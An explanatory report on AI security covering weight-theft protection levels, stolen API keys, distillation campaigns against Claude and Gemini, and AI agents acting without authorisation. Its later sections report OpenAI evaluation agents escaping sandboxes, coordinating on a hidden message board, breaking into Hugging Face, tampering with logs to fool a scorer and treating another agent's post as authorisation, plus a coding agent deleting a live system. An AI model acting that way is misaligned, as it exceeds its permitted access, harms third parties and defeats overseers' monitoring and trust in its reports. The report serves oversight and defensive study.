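RAND extended its framework to this problem in a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a nearly threefold improvement each year.

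Someone who steals weights gets one working model, while stealing an important insight may help them improve every model they build afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a rival AI company might gain more from the insight. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

Insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Participants in a RAND workshop said that even the attention mechanism, which underlies most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some of the most valuable insights are short and simple, so an insight's importance doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to steal.

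Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes of attack and define five levels of protection for insights. Their 20 experts considered human and organisational weaknesses highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker can learn a secret without hacking if an employee gives it away at a conference or a party. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method.

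The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, a programme against insider threats and separate network segments. At the top two levels, researchers might work in shielded rooms, undergo government-standard vetting and accept restrictions on travel and communication. A company can choose different levels for different assets. For instance, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

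### How secure AI companies are now

Companies describe individual security measures more readily than their overall level of security. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after its own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes, which restrict what software can do, and in virtual machines, which separate software from the underlying computer. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these environments.

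OpenAI designed these barriers to contain its agents, but they should also make it harder for a thief to send weights out of a research cluster. They don't show that the company has reached a particular security level. OpenAI's account includes little about staff access or suppliers, and the company has to run copies of its released models on systems that customers can reach over the internet.

Outside estimates don't establish whether a given company is closer to SL2 or SL4, which determines whether an insider or a foreign intelligence service could take its weights. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already use the simpler protections for insights. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice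 at AI companies does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. The task force exists to promote SL5, but its view that companies fall short is consistent with RAND's finding that SL5 needed technology that did not exist.

OpenAI suffered an internal breach in 2026. Its agents gave themselves greater privileges in software the company hosted and attacked its internal networks more than once, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack but not this breach, because it happened outside the period covered by the data OpenAI gave them. The breach was not a theft of weights, but an agent that can raise its own privileges poses some of the same dangers as a malicious employee. The draft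 SL5 standard treats AI models that try to copy themselves out of the network as a form of insider threat.

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none happened, since a successful spy would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

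Members of the US Congress do not seem to know much more than the public. In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper, reporting for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the few known thefts of weights with the many cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of using their models' answers to train other models.

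### The cost to research

The lower security levels cost relatively little, because much of what they require is already normal practice at a well-run technology company. The higher levels change how researchers work. Under the draft standard, a researcher could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. Every program would first have to be tested and signed, so a small correction that now takes minutes might have to wait for approval.

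The enclave's data limit could disrupt large training runs more. Companies may want to spread one run across several data centres, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. If those exchanges exceed the limit, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges of drives as a speculative possibility, and accept that training across several sites may be impossible under the limit.

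Protecting insights could slow research further, because compartmentalisation that keeps a spy from learning a whole method can also keep a researcher from learning that a colleague has solved the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as a set of files.

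Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of the slowdown. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the security measures that experts expected to do the most damage to productivity and company culture.

### Does weight theft matter less than it did?

Stolen weights may become less valuable as AI systems rely more on computing power when they run. A model can often produce better results when it works on a problem for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies as agents, but a thief with few chips could do neither on a large scale. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. If both countries used their chips equally well, China could run about one-sixteenth as many copies of a stolen model as the United States. Khanna's warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click is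 therefore exaggerated.

The argument is much weaker for misuse that needs little computing power. At the price RAND cited in 2024, ten million tokens would cost about $50. Newer models may cost more, but a criminal group that wants help with malware, or a small group planning a biological attack, doesn't need thousands of agents. Such groups would want stolen weights mainly to run a capable model without refusals or monitoring.

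The value of a stolen model also falls with time. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that gap persists, a Chinese company that stole a new American model would gain roughly half a year. If transferring the weights out took 93 days, the company would lose nearly half of that advantage, so a limit on outgoing data could be worthwhile even if nobody caught the thief.

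Half a year could still matter a great deal if the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief could use it to develop a better successor. This is the main case for SL5, and it depends on a forecast about automated research that may be wrong. The case for SL3 does not depend on that forecast, because criminals and disgruntled employees already exist. A company that invests heavily in refusals and classifiers has good reason to stop them from taking a copy that has neither.

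A company could prepare for SL5 without accepting all of its drawbacks now. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to build suitable facilities and influence chip designs early, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems sensible given the uncertainty, although six months is about as long as the lead the company would be trying to protect. A developer that waited for clear evidence of a state operation against it would probably act too late.

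Companies may also invest too little in security because it would slow their research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. RAND also expects that companies would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. When vetting staff, for example, an employer can interview a candidate's referees but can't check whether an intelligence agency already has information about the candidate.

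## Stolen access and copying through the API

An attacker can exploit a model without stealing its weights. Someone with a stolen API key can use the model on the developer's computers, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Both can happen even if the developer's defences around the weights work perfectly, because the attacker uses the same API as paying customers.

### What a stolen key gives a thief

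According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a thief who obtains AI credentials can sell them, run large amounts of work at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity.

A stolen key makes account-level monitoring much harder because the account's history belongs to the victim. If a software company sends 100,000 requests a day with its key and a thief adds 2,000, traffic rises by 2%, which could happen on any busy day. If the thief spreads the same work over 50 keys from companies of that size, each account's traffic rises by only 0.04%. A safety classifier may still flag some of the requests, but an investigator who looks up the account will find an established business that pays its bills, and banning it would punish the victim.

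A French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) used this method in the spring of 2026. The attacker built a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and rotated among them so that the requests blended with the owners' own traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The attacker targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations.

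Anthropic also investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The suspected affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. Anthropic does not report who eventually noticed the key was being misused.

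A Russian-speaking group attacked AI companies. It planted malicious instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group switched to those keys for its own attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried to access an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed. The report does not give the number of companies that lost keys.

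Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from its customers and never compromised its own systems. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction also matters for security, because a developer can protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service and still have little control over whether a customer leaves a key inside a mobile app.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen keys to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service, CyberScoop reported. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then identified four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as central to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to get into the accounts.

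The network had three tiers, according to Information Security Buzz. Creators developed the tools, providers distributed them, and users generated the forbidden content, which included intimate images of people who had not consented. The person who typed an abusive request might therefore have had no contact with whoever stole the key, and neither of them owned the account that Microsoft could see. Banning that account could not stop the people behind the business, which helps explain why Microsoft went to court. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, but they are more open to challenge there than they would be in a company blog post.

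### Who finds a leaked key first

Four parties may discover that a key has leaked, and they have different evidence.

| Who might notice | What they can notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Unexpected charges or requests at odd hours | Nobody checks the usage records, or the thief uses the key sparingly |
| The AI provider | Flagged requests, unfamiliar network addresses, a sudden change in the type of work | One key may serve thousands of legitimate users |
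| An operator of a public code scanner | The key itself, in code that anyone can read | The key is in a private system or a type of file that the scanner does not cover |
| A thief | The same public material, and anything taken in a break-in | Another party finds and cancels the key first |

Thieves search for exposed credentials on a scale that few customers would match. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for keys and passwords. Working credentials went straight to a Telegram group. The search tool is publicly available, and security teams use it too. A company that runs the same kind of scan before it publishes an app can remove any credentials it finds before thieves can get them.

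That precaution would not help when criminals tamper with software that the company trusts. In March 2026 a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to several AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) warned that the attack could expose many customers' AI keys. The thieves would then have the keys before any appeared in public code, where a scanner could find them.

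### What revocation can and cannot do

Revoking a key makes the provider reject any later request that uses it. Customers normally create a replacement and update every program that depends on the old key before revoking it. If a thief is already using the key, it may be better to revoke it at once, even though the customer's own product will stop working for a while.

Cancelling a stolen credential does not remove the intruder from the customer's systems. Anthropic describes malicious programs, disguised as AI tools, that stay on a victim's device and send each new login session to the attacker, who therefore receives the new credentials after a reset. Other criminals used their first credential to create more keys in the victim's cloud account, and those keys keep working after the customer cancels the original. The customer therefore has to find the break-in, remove the intruder and cancel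 everything the intruder could have copied or created.

### Reseller networks

Much of the demand for stolen keys comes from reseller networks. Some of their customers live in countries where the AI company does not offer its models, and others want a discount or anonymity. Resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and replace stolen keys as they run out.

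Google found that attackers could get much of the software they needed from public websites. Some programs register accounts automatically and pass the checks meant to stop bots, while others combine many accounts into a single point of access. One group linked to China used such a program to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

Pooling can defeat the usual searches for patterns, both within an account and across accounts. If a reseller spreads the requests of 1,000 users at random among 100 accounts, each account contains fragments of many people's work, and each person's work is scattered across many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers analyse network data to recognise the pooling service itself. Recognising the service may be enough to close the accounts, but it doesn't identify the users.

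Customers of these services also take a risk. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Some resellers save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them as training data. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used such transcripts. It also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of setting up a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic says this reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and takes that as a sign that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training.

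### Distillation, with and without permission

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers give a capable "teacher" model a large set of questions, collect its answers, and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and Google sells tools for it.

The technique can involve little data, as a small academic project shows. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated the answers and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model.

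Illicit distillation is the covert collection of a model's answers at scale to train a competing model without permission. "Illicit" is the AI companies' word. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and the companies' complaint rests largely on their terms of service. Using stolen payment cards and keys goes beyond breaching those terms, and it distinguishes the alleged campaigns from a university project more clearly than the training method does.

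A student model trained on another model's answers is also a less complete copy than stolen weights. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and the student's developer still needs computing power to train it. But the copier doesn't have to break into a data centre, and limiting outgoing data provides no protection because the service's purpose is to send out answers.

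### The campaigns Anthropic alleges

Anthropic first publicly accused Chinese developers in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September report covers seven China-based companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

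| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

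Alibaba's campaign involved more than twelve times as many exchanges as DeepSeek's in total, but its daily average was only about twice as high. Not every exchange produced a stolen training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research infrastructure.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba have grown quickly. In a June letter to US senators, the company counted nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September total covers a different but overlapping period, and the September report doesn't reconcile the two figures. Alibaba may have increased its activity over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to it.

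At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A legitimate customer-service program could easily send that many. But Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that the accounts all added the same fixed text to their requests, which allowed Anthropic to treat the activity as a single coordinated effort. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

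Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly collected some of their data from their own customers. Anthropic says that both companies silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained live passwords or confidential company documents. One engineer, who had chosen a Chinese model to build a system for a state-owned company, unknowingly sent internal code to an American model.

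### Replies and outside evidence

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Zhipu did not immediately respond in October either.

On 8 September, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since 2024. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. The state-run Global Times reported that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

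Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, had made a similar argument in June. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). These replies defend distillation in general but do not address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts or forwarded their customers' requests without telling them.

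A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents makes the general accusation more credible. It found that training on American models' answers had spread from academic experiments into industry. This evidence does not come from the AI companies, but much of it describes work that people were willing to publish, so it can't confirm a secret campaign or its size. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that neither the US advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on the practice.

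Google has found similar activity against its Gemini models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, while Anthropic's published cases all concern China. This may be because Anthropic chose to publish the largest campaigns, or because the two companies attract different copiers.

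### Countermeasures and their cost

Anthropic uses metadata and other signs of irregular activity to try to link a group of accounts to one organisation before banning any of them. It then acts against the whole group.

Separate classifiers look for attempts to extract training data. Anthropic also makes Claude's answers less useful to copiers. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and copiers value that text because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Anthropic now shows users a summary of the reasoning instead. Google summarises Gemini's reasoning too, and says it has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse.

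When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require identification and ban accounts whose holders do not provide it. This should slow down a reseller who opens accounts under invented names. It would do less against a thief using a real company's API key, since the company could pass the check.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer measures have cut the data copiers obtain by around 90% to 99%. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimated reduction comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long the defences will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment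 protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The estimate could also be too high if some copiers have switched to methods that Anthropic hasn't detected.

Some support comes from Chinese researchers, who told the technology site 36Kr that data they once obtained in a single attempt now takes up to ten, according to CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026). Ten attempts per result would match the lower end of Anthropic's range. But this account is second-hand and based on a few interviews, and OpenAI had tightened its own controls over the same period.

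These defences also affect honest customers. On a busy service, even an error rate just under 0.1% can mean thousands of wrongly blocked requests a day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive, which can also affect legitimate users. Some developers also had to change their software to comply with new restrictions on conversations. Anthropic loses revenue too, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

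A doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says that Anthropic ended his sessions and moved him to a weaker model whenever he tried to train a model (*Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения*, 2026). He says he used an open-weight model to generate training examples and Claude only to manage the process, so he believes he was a false positive. The headline refers to mass blocking, but the article relies on his account alone, and Anthropic had not commented. If he is right, the controls restricted research that did not copy Claude's answers.

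### Do safeguards carry over to the copy?

Anthropic argues that illicit distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because the copy lacks the original's safeguards. The strength of this claim has varied. In February Anthropic said that copies were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and in September that they "do not transfer". In its October post, it said only that copiers can reproduce capabilities without creating "proportionally robust safeguards".

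The September wording is correct for the defences outside the model, because a student model can't acquire classifiers, logs or account bans from Claude's answers.

It is less clear whether refusals carry over. If the collected answers include Claude's refusals, a student trained on them may learn to refuse similar requests. A copier interested in programming skill would probably discard those examples or never ask the questions that produce them. The copier could also do its own safety training and add its own filters. To measure what carries over, researchers could train one student on Claude's answers and an identical one on answers from another source, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's September report does not include such a comparison.

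According to the report, Anthropic found in its own research that distillation from a leading model helped a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that holds up, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep those capabilities out of a copy. The finding doesn't show, however, that the original model's refusals fail to carry over along with its abilities.

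Anthropic's main example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A US government testing centre judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. That assessment doesn't show how much of the ability came from American models. The October wording is therefore the easiest to defend, because the safeguards on a copy depend mostly on what its developer chooses to add.

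### Zhipu's move to less protected models

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says that Fable's stricter cyber safeguards made the data worse and that Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They used the other company's model as the main teacher and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

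The word "expressly" suggests that Anthropic saw the employees state their reason, but Anthropic does not publish the messages. The claim also makes its newest safeguards look good. Still, the claim is consistent with the case of the bird flu researcher, who worked with Anthropic's weaker models because classifiers blocked the stronger ones. We can't tell from one campaign how often copiers switch, or whether some give up instead.

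If Anthropic's account is accurate, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from finding a capable teacher model elsewhere. To prevent that, the other company would also have had to strengthen its defences, or at least have known that Zhipu would target its model. Anthropic could have closed part of the gap itself by replacing the weaker safeguards it had left on its own model, Opus 4.6.

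## AI agents that act without authorisation

So far, the defences have been used against people who wanted a harmful answer or a stolen model. An AI agent can also break into a computer while working on a legitimate task from its developer. In that case, investigators have no malicious user to find and no account to ban.

On 8 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked its internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agent kept working and attacked another piece of OpenAI's software in a failed attempt to get online. The request was for an ordinary office task, so a safety classifier that checked only the request would not have detected the attack.

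### Following actions and containing the agent

Monitoring has to cover what an agent does, including the commands it runs, the credentials it uses and the computers it contacts. Developers can also monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, which may describe a plan before the agent carries it out. When a monitor finds a problem, staff have to stop the agent and withdraw its access.

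Controls that keep intruders away from model weights do not necessarily keep an agent inside its sandbox, so security has to cover both. Agents are difficult to contain because they start with valid credentials and need some access to be useful, and every service they can reach is a possible way out.

An AI agent can cause damage without escaping containment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, cites a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud company gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Requiring a person to approve destructive actions might have prevented the outage, whereas stronger barriers against intruders would not have.

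If an agent escapes, the owner of the system it enters may notice before the developer does, as happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

### How the Hugging Face attack began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. They exploited flaws in this service to get online and also used it to leave messages for one another.

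Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

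Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as searching for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the correct final answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

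### The detection timeline

The table combines the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, an OpenAI team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | An alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
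| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7–8 July | Got online again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
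| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation |
| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI contained them | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
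| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after they first extracted data from one of its servers. That was quick by computer security standards, but the agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

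OpenAI received its first useful alert more than eight days after the break-in began. The alert concerned credentials in OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had gone on to attack after Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger it. If the agents had stopped there, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the incident.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI made the connection when it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's software service during its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence for four days after the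 attack became public.

### What Hugging Face could and could not tell

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a combination of security warnings, which it had used a language model to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model powered the system or who was running it. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

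Safeguards at other AI companies then slowed the investigation, an example of how the dual-use problem affects defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu that it could run on its own computers.

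The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cyber evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

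Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, a security expert, nevertheless asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. The absence of intent may matter to a court, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

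### Which defences failed

Containment failed first. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they all depended on one service that did, and many used the same credential for it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others and were online again within two days. OpenAI had treated the problem mainly as a fault in the service, and the agents that had exploited it resumed the same evaluation.

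The human response also failed. Responders to the June alert had already linked the evaluation to an improvised message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and says in a blog post of the same day that they "should have".

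OpenAI had software that monitored models' chains of thought, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had refined its monitoring techniques using lessons from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the software would detect an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the evaluation.

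Safety training had some effect. A few agents described the attack as unethical and declined to take part, and at least one interfered with the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, some after noting that it was outside their task. One agent paused because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then treated another agent's post of "GO" on the board as authorisation.

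### When the record itself is false

Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent had tampered with the log so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. These cases were small, obvious tests. The tampering was aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

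OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless those monitors rely on a different record from the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Either way, a developer needs logs from outside the agent's environment, such as network records, to check the agent's transcript. The agents did not try to falsify their chains of thought, which is a good reason to monitor those too, as long as models continue to write their plans openly.

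The investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

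The investigators had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found several mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings in May and June mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI had little reason to invent failures that embarrass it, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other failures.

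### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

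This reverses the decision that staff made in June, when the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Acting within an hour would also have been fast enough to interrupt the later stages of the attack on Hugging Face. The burden on staff depends on the number of false alarms. If an evaluation launched 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one in 1,000, staff would have to clear 20 alerts or keep pausing the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to shut down evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

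OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let a model reach the internet. It also shut down the research model and locked away its weights.

OpenAI's early tests suggest that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software from its public products. Even so, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents should expect some to try. It took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the others.

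### Longer delays elsewhere

Other incidents took longer to emerge. SBS News reported in September 2026, and The Straits Times in October, that an AI agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and that the access was discovered in August, between one and three months later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest evaluations took place in April, three to four months before the announcement. That gap is an upper limit on the detection delay, because Anthropic may have found the breaches before it announced them.

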